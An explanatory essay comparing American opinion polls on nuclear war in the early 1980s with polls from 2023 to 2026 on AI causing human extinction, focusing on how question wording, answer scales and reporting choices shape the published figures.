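# Polls on nuclear war in the 1980s and on AI extinction in the 2020s: a comparison

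## The nuclear polls and the AI polls

Opinion polls about nuclear war and about human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) record what the public says about disasters on a scale nobody has lived through. The nuclear polls go back to 1945. Alarm peaked in the early 1980s, when nearly half of Americans told Gallup that a nuclear war was likely within ten years. The AI polls began in earnest in 2023. They cover the possibility that AI systems will become more capable than the people who build them and cause human extinction, whether by escaping human control or in some other way. Nearly half of Americans have said they are worried about this too. The main reason to compare the two sets of polls is that researchers have had forty years to work out what the nuclear answers meant and only a few to do the same for AI. Most of the evidence on both topics is American and may not hold elsewhere.

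### The early 1980s

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had eased during the 1970s, in what was called détente, but by 1982 little of it was left. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* lists shocks since 1978, including the hostage crisis in Iran, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the collapse of the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and martial law in Poland. Ronald Reagan, elected president in 1980, was enlarging the nuclear arsenal along with the rest of the armed forces. Smith notes in *Red in the Morning* that commentators began to talk of a "Second Cold War", though the Chicago Council was struck by how little the public's basic attitudes to foreign policy had changed over this period.

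The main popular response was the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. About 77% of Americans backed a mutual freeze, according to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a social psychologist's review of more than 50 studies (Fiske, 1986). But when TIME magazine asked about the movement itself, only 32% called it a genuine grass-roots drive, and 54% thought it consisted mostly of habitual protesters.

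The freeze rested on a belief that a full nuclear exchange would end civilisation. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, reported that Americans now thought their country could "neither win nor survive" one. Fiske reports that the share who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70%. The theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from burning cities darken and freeze the planet, reached the public only in October 1983, through an article by the astronomer Carl Sagan. By then the expectation of war was already falling from its 1982 peak, as Powell (2023) shows in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a thesis on the media and the polls of that year.

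Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, drew on more than 500 surveys about nuclear weapons and arms control from 1938 to 1988. In the 1980s, Gallup and the Roper Organization ran such polls, as did news organizations such as the Los Angeles Times, Newsweek, and ABC News with the Washington Post. TIME hired the firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White. Powell found 44 questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. Interviewers asked all of them by telephone or face to face, using probability samples, in which people are chosen at random and every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen.

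The most ambitious example was Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of high school seniors by the University of Michigan. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports that it surveyed between 16,662 and 18,924 students each spring, at about 130 schools across 48 states. Unlike most adult polls, which asked about a war, it asked about extinction. Students could agree or disagree that nuclear or biological annihilation would "probably be the fate of all mankind within my lifetime". In 1976 a little over a fifth agreed or mostly agreed; by 1982, 35% of boys and 36% of girls did. Of the period's regular questions, this one is the closest to what pollsters now ask about AI. But most of the class of 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

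### From ChatGPT to the extinction polls

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought conversational AI to the general public. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems, which cited "profound risks to society and humanity". On 3 April the online polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

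The most famous warning came after that poll, on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people working in AI had signed. YouGov had recorded the public's concern eight weeks before the statement, but the question just before its extinction item had described the pause letter and quoted its warning.

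YouGov has returned to the subject several times since. It found 43% concerned in November 2023, and in 2025 it reported that concern had risen since March of that year. It has also asked questions that do not belong to the same series. YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. In a later survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 41% concerned.

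The other regular pollsters mostly track milder concerns. Quinnipiac University's trend questions (2026) are about work. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. The long-running question in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup, in its surveys with Bentley University, has asked whether AI does more harm than good. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter regulation, asks voters about catastrophe and threats to human existence, but it polls to inform a campaign. Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts long-run trends, says that comparable long-term data on opinion about AI is rare and names YouGov's repeated surveys among the few exceptions. Tracking the fear of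 extinction over time therefore depends heavily on YouGov.

YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online, so they are not a probability sample. For its second extinction poll, on 7–11 April 2023, YouGov drew a random set of people from a large government survey, selected 1,000 panel members who resembled them, and weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, education and past vote. Interviewers in the 1980s sought out people who had not signed up to take surveys, and this difference affects who is represented in the results.

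### What a question can measure

Pollsters in both eras have asked likelihood questions, about how probable an event is, and worry questions, about how concerned or afraid the respondent is. Newspapers tend to conflate the two. In late 1983 the Roper Organization asked how likely the United States and Russia were to become involved in a nuclear war in the next five to ten years. According to Powell, 17% answered "very likely" and 26% "fairly likely". In June of the same year, Yankelovich's interviewers read out a list of problems and asked whether each one worried people a lot, a little or not at all, and 51% said they worried a lot about nuclear war.

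How much people worry about a catastrophe is a poor guide to how likely they think it is. In April 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one. The high school surveys show the same gap within individuals. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found a very low correlation between how often students worried about nuclear war ("nuclear concern") and whether they expected annihilation ("nuclear despair"). Students high in concern took an interest in government, while those high in despair, as Powell recounts, tended to avoid politics and to feel worthless.

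Pollsters also record every reply on an answer scale. Roper offered verbal labels. At the end of 1983, Gallup asked people to put a number on the chance of a world war within ten years, and 52% put it at 50% or higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* uses this result to study how fear affects saving. The period that a forecast covers, ten years in Gallup's question, is its horizon. Horizons matter a good deal in questions about extinction. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and 51% said so of the next thousand years.

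Pollsters usually measure salience, or how much people think about a subject without being prompted, by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. In December 1983, weeks after about 100 million people had watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, 18% named something related to nuclear war and 52% named the economy, by Powell's count. There is a similar gap for AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that in a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

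Affect is the good or bad feeling that a subject arouses. YouGov (2026) measured it on its own by asking people to tick the words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". But affect can also influence answers to a likelihood question, when someone calls an event probable because the subject frightens them.

### 48% and 46%

Given these distinctions, the best-known figures from the two eras seem less comparable. In April 1982, 48% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would be in a nuclear war within ten years, and 45% thought it unlikely (Moore, *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*, Gallup, 1998). In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

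| | April 1982 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Gallup | YouGov |
| Event | The United States becomes involved in a nuclear war | AI causes the end of the human race |
| Type of question | Likelihood | Worry |
| Horizon | Ten years | None |
| Result | 48% likely, 45% unlikely | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

The 1982 figure is also high for its time. Powell averaged that year's questions about the likelihood of nuclear war, which covered different time spans, and got 40%. The AI total was again 46% when YouGov repeated the question a few days later, without the pause letter before it and with eight other possible causes of extinction on the list.

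Some later polls make it possible to compare the two threats using the same question. In the second April 2023 survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 20 points more than for AI. The gap in perceived likelihood was wider, at 70% to 44%. When YouGov asked in late 2025 whether the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, almost the same question as in 1982, 46% said it was. That matches the percentage concerned about AI in 2023, even though the 2023 survey found much more concern about nuclear weapons. The similarity between the earlier 48% for nuclear war and the 46% for AI is a coincidence of wording and cannot show that Americans now fear AI as they once feared the bomb.

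Events also can't show whether the AI figure is reliable. Gallup's respondents in 1982 made a forecast that ran until April 1992. If the war had come, survivors could probably have confirmed the forecast, and after that date anyone could see that the war had not come. Nobody could ever confirm a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left, and if the forecast has no deadline, it can't be proved wrong either. People who forecast extinction therefore can't build the kind of record of hits and misses that leads people to trust weather forecasters and election pollsters.

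The answer may be a considered estimate, a feeling that the respondent has turned into a probability, or a way of expressing a feeling or loyalty, such as distrust of technology companies, more than any view of the odds. The nuclear polls give some reason for caution about treating it as a considered estimate. Graham found that Americans were extremely aware of nuclear issues but knew very little of the detail. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) reports that about three-quarters wrongly believed their country had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons. Yet 70% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and it is hard to see how one worked-out picture of such a war could have produced both answers. Graham thought that part of the confusion lay with the people reading the polls, who expected replies to fit experts' policy debates. "People answer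 the specific question that is asked," he wrote, and he published the contradictory results as they stood before attempting to explain them.

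## What event the question names

Graham observed that people answer the specific question they are asked, and this matters most for the event the question names. In the early 1980s pollsters asked about a world war, a nuclear war, a nuclear war with a particular enemy, and the respondent's own chances of living through one. A nuclear war that kills everybody is still a nuclear war, so nobody can consistently think nuclear extinction is more likely than nuclear war. A pollster who names a broader or milder event should therefore expect a higher figure, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

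Polls on missile defence had already shown how much wording can change people's answers. Graham reviewed 46 national polls on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to stop nuclear missiles in flight. Some found majorities against it, and others found as many as 75% in favour. People tended to support the plan when interviewers stressed defence, and to reject it when interviewers mentioned cost or nuclear weapons.

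### From a world war to one's own survival

The table below lists the events roughly from broadest to narrowest, with the pollsters' words in quotation marks. Powell collected most of the questions put to adults, and Beardslee reports the two put to teenagers.

| Pollster and date | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, end of 1983 | A world war | Ten years | 52% put the chance at 50% or higher |
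| Gallup, April 1982 | The United States gets into a nuclear war | Ten years | 48% likely |
| Roper, late 1983 | "the United States and Russia will become involved in a nuclear war" | Five to ten years | 43% very or fairly likely |
| Media General/Associated Press, February 1986 | A nuclear war "with the Soviets" and, separately, "with the Chinese" | Fifteen years | 12.5% likely, averaged over the two |
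| Gallup, spring 1984, ages 13–18 | A nuclear war starts | Lifetime | 51% somewhat likely, 15% very likely |
| Monitoring the Future, spring 1982, high school seniors | Annihilation, nuclear or biological, is "the fate of all mankind" | Lifetime | 35% of boys and 36% of girls agreed or mostly agreed |
| Newsweek, March 1982 | "your chances of living through" a limited nuclear war | None | 51% poor, 38% fifty-fifty, 9% good |
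| Los Angeles Times, November 1985 | "would you want to survive an all-out nuclear war, or not?" | None | 63% no, 31% yes |

In a 1954 survey, the average respondent put the chance of another world war at fifty-fifty. Fiske reports that, from 1946 on, between 63% and 79% of Americans believed any later major war would have to be nuclear. But a sizeable minority thought a major war could stay conventional, so they could expect a world war without expecting a nuclear one. In 1982 NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, asked an even broader question, whether people expected the United States to "fight in another war within the next ten years". Someone who foresaw a small conventional war could say yes, so the answers are weak evidence of fear of the bomb.

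Answers also depend on which enemy the question names. The 12.5% from February 1986 is the lowest figure in Powell's yearly series, and Powell attributes it to thin data or perhaps a calm period in relations with Moscow. The choice of enemies probably contributed too, because the figure averages a question about the Soviet Union with one about China. The two results must add up to 25%, so at most a quarter of respondents expected a war with the Soviet Union, even if nobody expected one with China. That is still far below Roper's 43%, so the China question can't explain the whole drop. Powell also counted people who told the Los Angeles Times that nuclear war was "inevitable", which is a much stronger claim than "likely". In any long series built from different questions, some of the movement from year to year may come from changes in the event pollsters asked about.

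People do not always distinguish carefully between events. In late 2025, YouGov found that 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving their country was likely within ten years, and 44% thought it likely that terrorists or criminals would use a nuclear weapon in the United States. The two events would have different causes and very different death tolls, yet the figures are almost the same. Some respondents may have answered both questions the same way because they were judging nuclear danger in general.

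### Fiske's one in three

Pollsters in the 1980s rarely asked adults whether a nuclear war would end the human race. They usually asked how likely a war was and, separately, what chance the respondent had of surviving it. Fiske combined the answers and concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance that the war happens times the chance of dying if it does. For the chance of war, Fiske used two local surveys from 1983. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average, and people in Chicago put it at one-half. For the chance of dying, Fiske used a Gallup poll in which about 70% rated their own chances of survival as poor.

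Fiske gives the result without the steps, and "poor" is not a number, so any reconstruction needs an assumption. If the 70% who said "poor" meant a one-in-ten chance of living, and everybody else meant an even chance, the average chance of survival would be 22% and the average chance of dying 78%. Multiplying 78% by Pittsburgh's one-third gives 26%, and by Chicago's one-half gives 39%, so one in three is between the two results.

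One in three is a reasonable summary, but nobody in these surveys gave that figure. Multiplying two averages also gives the right answer only if people's views on war and on survival are unrelated. Suppose half the public thinks war is certain but would not harm them, and the other half thinks war is impossible but would kill them. The average chance of war and the average chance of dying in it are both one-half, so the product is one-quarter, even though nobody expects to die in a war.

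Real opinion was far less extreme, though Fiske describes two small groups whose views would shift the figure in opposite directions. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought war was fairly likely but survivable. Antinuclear activists thought it was preventable but not survivable, and in some studies they also rated it more likely than other people did.

The respondent's own death is also a different event from extinction. Someone who lives next to a missile base can expect to die in a war that most of humanity survives. Beardslee describes a 1981 survey of 13- and 14-year-olds in the Dutch city of Groningen. Most of the children believed that a nuclear war would come and destroy their city, but only about half, or slightly fewer, thought they would not survive. The survey apparently included no question about the rest of humanity.

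Some adults, however, made no distinction between nuclear war and extinction. When Fiske and colleagues asked people by telephone to describe a nuclear war, one answered, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." For a respondent like that, a question about the likelihood of nuclear war was a question about the end of the world. The 48% in Gallup's April 1982 poll must include some people who were thinking of extinction and others who were thinking of a few destroyed cities, and there is no way to tell how many of each.

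### The closest nuclear match

Monitoring the Future's statement about annihilation left less room for doubt. It covers the whole species, sets a horizon, and asks for agreement that the event is more likely than not. It isn't a pure nuclear question, since a student who feared germ warfare could also agree. Beardslee reports a steady rise over the seven graduating classes from 1976 to 1982:

| Students who agreed or mostly agreed | 1976 | 1982 |
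|---|---|---|
| Boys | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Only slightly more than 15% of the class of 1982 disagreed with the statement, so about half of the students were somewhere in between.

Gallup's 1984 survey of teenagers had almost the same time horizon but asked only whether a nuclear war would start. About two-thirds called that at least somewhat likely, while about 35% had expected annihilation two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the ages, years and answer scales differ, but it suggests that asking about extinction instead of war cut the share of respondents who expected the event by nearly half. By contrast, Beardslee cites West German polls in which about half of people aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world.

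In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about a similar event over a similar period: how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 50 years, which is not far off a teenager's remaining lifetime. It estimated that 22% of the population thought this at least moderately likely. On this comparison, teenagers in 1982 were more pessimistic about nuclear or biological annihilation than adults in 2023 were about AI. This comparison of the two eras is fairer than setting Gallup's 48% beside YouGov's 46%, although it compares teenagers with adults and both figures may have changed since.

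### Concern and despair

Monitoring the Future also asked students how often they worried about the chance of nuclear war. Among boys, the share who worried often rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, and the share who never worried fell from 19.9% to 4.6%. Worry and the expectation of annihilation were both rising, and the same students may have accounted for both increases.

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished nuclear concern from nuclear despair, and the two were only weakly related. Their definition of despair, which Powell quotes, also included doubt that the human race would survive.

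*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that concern was associated with a belief that political action works and with opposition to unilateral disarmament, while despair was associated with acting out and signs of poor mental health. The paper concludes that "nuclear anxiety", a term that does not distinguish the two, is too muddled to support firm conclusions about either politics or mental health.

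The correlation is probably low because people worry most about dangers they think somebody can still avert. Beardslee describes a 1983 study of 913 students in California in which those who worried most about nuclear war were also more hopeful that it could be prevented and scored better on self-esteem.

In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* (1986), Diamond and Bachman found that young people had not become fatalistic over the decade and tended to fall back on the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem. The paper suggests that warnings about how soon a war might come would influence the public more than warnings about how terrible it would be. If so, respondents think about the size of a catastrophe and its closeness separately, and a question that names an enormous event without a date may not measure what worries them.

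Similarly, people in the Rethink Priorities poll who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it, and this link was stronger than the link between worrying and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and other everyday harms are easier to picture. Worry about AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean worry about extinction, and even people who expect extinction may not spend much time worrying.

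### The AI questions of 2025 and 2026

AI pollsters usually skip the intermediate event and ask about the catastrophe directly, but they word it differently. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults, and 53% thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). In June 2026, 27% of registered voters in the poll that Jain describes said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaigning organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, asked about a milder event, "significant harm to humanity".

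The table lists these alongside YouGov's questions on the end of the human race and two that the AI Policy Institute asked voters in 2023, one of them about that year's extinction statement. Quotation marks again show question text, and the other entries follow the pollsters' summaries.

| Poll | Event or proposal | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | Likelihood | 53% very or somewhat likely |
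| Jain, June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likelihood | 27% likely |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Advanced AI, developed without proper safeguards, causes significant harm to humanity | Conditional likelihood | About half, very likely |
| YouGov, June 2025 | AI causes the end of the human race on Earth | Worry | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | A technology causes the end of the human race on Earth | Worry | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
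| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Worry about a possibility | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Possibility | 76% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Priority | 70% agreed |

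### Accounting for the spread

The extinction figure of 27% and the survival figure of 73% are 46 points and about four months apart. Americans' fear of AI surely did not nearly triple over one summer. YouGov's second survey of April 2023 helps to break the gap down, because YouGov asked the same people how likely AI was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it. 44% called it likely and 46% were concerned.

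The 27% and YouGov's 44% come from much the same type of question about much the same event. The 17-point difference must therefore come from who answered, the options they had, what came earlier in the questionnaire, or the three years between the polls. The figure is only two points higher, at 46%, when the question asks about worry instead of likelihood. The remaining 27 points, from 46% to 73%, come with the change from ending the human race to possibly threatening its survival, together with whatever changed between 2023 and 2026.

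Some of those 27 points could reflect the news, since the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed people after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. But the AI Policy Institute got 76% in 2023, when YouGov's figures were in the mid-forties, by asking whether AI could eventually pose such a threat. This suggests that the main cause is the milder event in the question, a threat rather than extinction. People can survive a threat, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can honestly say that AI "could" threaten human survival and be concerned about it.

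Some of the 73% may not have had runaway AI in mind. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A respondent picturing a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would have counted towards the 73%.

The gap between "destroy humanity" at 53% and YouGov's 44% for ending the human race is smaller, at nine points. If opinion did not change between April 2023 and October 2025, the wording could explain all of it. "Destroy" is a looser word than "extinct". The columnist who wrote up the results for Android Central expected no killer robots, and imagined the "fall of humanity" as a dystopia full of convincing falsehoods, in which people would still be alive. The question also came late in a long questionnaire, after at least 19 others about AI, including several on addiction to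 chatbots and romance with them. One survey can't show what effect that had.

In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", yet 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. They may have been careless, or they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "could well happen", which would let them call two incompatible outcomes likely. If they read it that way, some of the 53% also meant only that the outcome was possible.

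The list also resembles the two-part approach of the nuclear polls, because losing control of AI, like nuclear war, is an intermediate event. Loss of control was expected by 63% and the destruction of humanity by 53%, a drop of about a sixth. Among American teenagers in the 1980s, the drop from nuclear war to annihilation was nearly half. This is weak evidence, because the AI items appeared side by side in one survey and the nuclear items did not. But it fits the idea that people could picture a nuclear war with survivors more clearly than they can picture humanity carrying on after losing control of AI.

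### Worry, priorities and conditions

Asking about likelihood rather than worry can change a poll's result. In April 2023 the two measures differed by only two points for AI, but they differed by more for other threats in the same survey, such as an act of God. Given Diamond and Bachman's finding, similar totals are no reason to think that the same people gave both answers.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be bad, or that the thought makes them anxious. Its own survey, later the same month, asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, which is a far broader question than extinction. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and under 10% worried a lot. In the autumn of 1981, Newsweek had separated concern about nuclear war from frequent worry by offering respondents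 a choice of descriptions. By Powell's account, 18% said they frequently thought and worried about it, while 47% were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. A poll that asked only about concern could have combined these groups and reported 65%.

Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement is different again, because the statement sets a priority and makes no forecast. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still agree. The statement also assumes that there is a risk to reduce, and puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which people already take seriously. When Rethink Priorities (2023) polled the public on the statement three days after its publication, it asked separately whether people agreed with it and whether they supported it.

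The 70% who agreed in the AI Policy Institute's poll were answering a question about priority, and the 27% who called extinction likely in June 2026 were answering one about likelihood, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The nuclear polls had the same pattern. About 77% of Americans wanted a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, although Fiske judged that the average person thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The two AI polls are three years apart, so the word "priority" alone can't explain the 43-point gap. But even if the same people answered both questions on the same day, there would be no reason to expect similar figures.

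The Future of Life Institute's question adds a condition. About half of its respondents thought significant harm to humanity "very likely" if companies and governments develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Someone confident that regulators will require safeguards can give this answer and still expect things to turn out well. Similarly, 63% to 79% of Americans over the years believed that any major war would be nuclear, but far fewer thought such a war was coming. The institute's question is also about a much smaller harm than extinction, so its result sets no useful lower or upper limit on how many people expect human extinction.

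Asking about a broader event doesn't always raise the figure, even when it logically should. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so anyone concerned that either will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. Yet YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" in early 2026, slightly fewer than the 43% concerned about AI the previous June, though the difference is within the margin of error. Both figures are well below the 66% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. People can only react to the dangers a question brings to mind, and most respondents to the "technology" question were presumably thinking of phones, computers and the internet, which the survey also asked about, rather than nuclear weapons.

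The AI figure is lowest when people must choose among causes. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI and 42% would choose nuclear war. That same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be right, since a person can be concerned about several catastrophes but can name only one as the most likely.

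## How the answer is recorded

Two pollsters can ask about the same event in the same week and publish very different figures because they record the replies differently. One may offer labels such as "fairly likely", while the other asks for a percentage. Most polls on nuclear war and AI have used labels, which let people answer quickly and without arithmetic. But respondents have to judge what each label means, and whoever reports the results chooses which responses to add together.

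### What the labels leave open

Roper's late 1983 figure of 43% for a nuclear war with Russia combines "very likely" and "fairly likely" answers. "Fairly likely" may have meant a 70% chance to one person and 30%, a high chance for a nuclear war, to another. Gallup's 1984 total for teenagers depends even more on the vaguer label, since about three-quarters of it came from "somewhat likely" answers.

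Professional analysts also understand the same phrase to mean different probabilities. In 1951 the American intelligence official Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about 65%, but later found that colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%. He wanted analysts to state explicit probabilities, but most are still reluctant to do so, according to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

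Some organisations give each label a fixed range of probabilities. On the European Food Safety Authority's scale, "likely" means 66–90%, "very likely" 90–95% and "almost certain" 99–100%. The experts who used it for *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, an assessment of ways to treat animal by-products, received training in the scale and then had nearly five weeks to make their judgements. The United Nations' climate panel has a similar system, in which "unlikely" means 0–33%. Opinion polls normally don't give respondents these ranges, and *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment with the climate panel's phrases, notes that people differ a good deal in the numbers they attach to those phrases.

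Even a key that defines probability words doesn't remove all the confusion. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. When people saw a number, their interpretations were closer to the official meanings and they were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. The experiment tested how people understand someone else's forecast, but if words are unclear for that purpose, they are unlikely to convey a poll respondent's own estimate precisely.

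### One poll and several headlines

A poll's result can depend heavily on which answers are added together, as a 2026 survey shows. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, amid public warnings from AI company leaders, and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Another 15% thought the risk very small and 7% thought there was none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

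A newspaper could truthfully print any of these headlines:

| Possible headline | Labels added together | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly eight in ten Americans see some risk that AI could destroy humanity | All except "none" | 78% |
| Most Americans see at least a moderate risk | Almost certain, significant, moderate | 63% |
| Nearly half of Americans see a moderate risk at most | Moderate, very small, none | 48% |
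| Fewer than four in ten Americans see a significant risk | Almost certain, significant | 37% |
| One in six Americans thinks it almost certain | Almost certain | 17% |

If the 26% who said "moderate" are counted with the pessimists, a clear majority sees a serious danger. Otherwise, only a minority does. This choice shifts the result by 26 points, more than ten times the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points.

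The news reports all counted the moderates with the pessimists, but described the total differently. Politico, as quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), used the phrase "a real possibility", which is about as precise as Kent's "serious possibility". Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), presented a judgement about risk as a fear. Landymore (2026) rounded the 63% up to "about two thirds" and used a stronger word in the title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

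The labels do not form a clean scale of probability. "Almost certain" describes how likely something is, but "significant" and "moderate" describe a risk, which people may judge partly by how bad the outcome would be. Someone could reasonably call a one-in-fifty chance of human extinction significant. In the poll of registered voters that Jain describes, taken about three months before the Politico poll, 27% called extinction from AI likely, more than the 17% in the Politico poll who said "almost certain" and fewer than the 37% who said at least "significant". If opinion did not change much over the summer, most of those who said "moderate", and some who said "significant", probably thought AI would not destroy humanity.

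"Almost certain" is also hard to take literally. On the food safety scale, it would mean that one American in six puts the probability of humanity's destruction at 99% or more. Some may believe that, but others may have answered expressively, choosing the strongest label to show how alarmed or angry they were. The word "could" may also have mattered. Landymore writes that 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everybody out, and respondents who understood the question that way might have been certain only that it was possible.

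### What people mean by 50%

Asking for a number avoids the problem of interpreting labels. When Gallup asked Americans in 1983 how likely a world war was within ten years, 52% put the chance at 50% or higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that this share had fallen to 29% by 1989. The 52% includes everybody who answered exactly 50%, so it doesn't show that most Americans expected a world war. Someone who answers 50% may think war and peace equally likely, or may not have an estimate at all.

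The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied this habit in surveys about health. Several surveys had asked people for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and far too many answers were exactly 50%, which made a "blip" on a chart of the answers. Their paper *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (1999) reports two studies that compared questions with a blank for the number to questions with a printed scale of possible answers. The blip appeared only with the blank. They concluded that some people who had to supply their own number wrote 50 because they were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech often means "I have no idea".

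Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, then examined what makes the blip at 50% larger or smaller. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They expected 50% to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with little education or difficulty with numbers.

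In these health studies, researchers could tell that too many people answered 50% because the true death rates are known and mostly far from 50%. Nobody knows the true chance of a world war, so a cluster of answers at 50% is harder to dismiss. A pollster could still check whether 50% is much more common than 40% or 60%, as it would be if people were using it as a phrase rather than a number. People are unlikely to be more confident about the odds of a world war or human extinction than about their own health, so the problem is probably at least as bad in these polls.

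People who answer 50% because they have no idea can affect a poll's results. Suppose a pollster asks ten people for the chance of some catastrophe. Six have an estimate and answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 25%. The other four don't have one and write 50%.

| | The six with an estimate | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8% | 24.8% |
| Median | 5% | 17.5% |
| Share answering 50% or higher | 0% | 40% |

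The four extra people know nothing about the catastrophe, but their answers triple the mean. They also raise the share at 50% or higher, which is how Gallup's 1983 result is usually given, from zero to 40%. The median is less affected when fewer people are guessing. With only two answers of 50%, the median would be 7.5% and the mean 18.5%. The effect also depends on the other six people, because if they had all answered around 90%, the answers of 50% would have lowered the mean.

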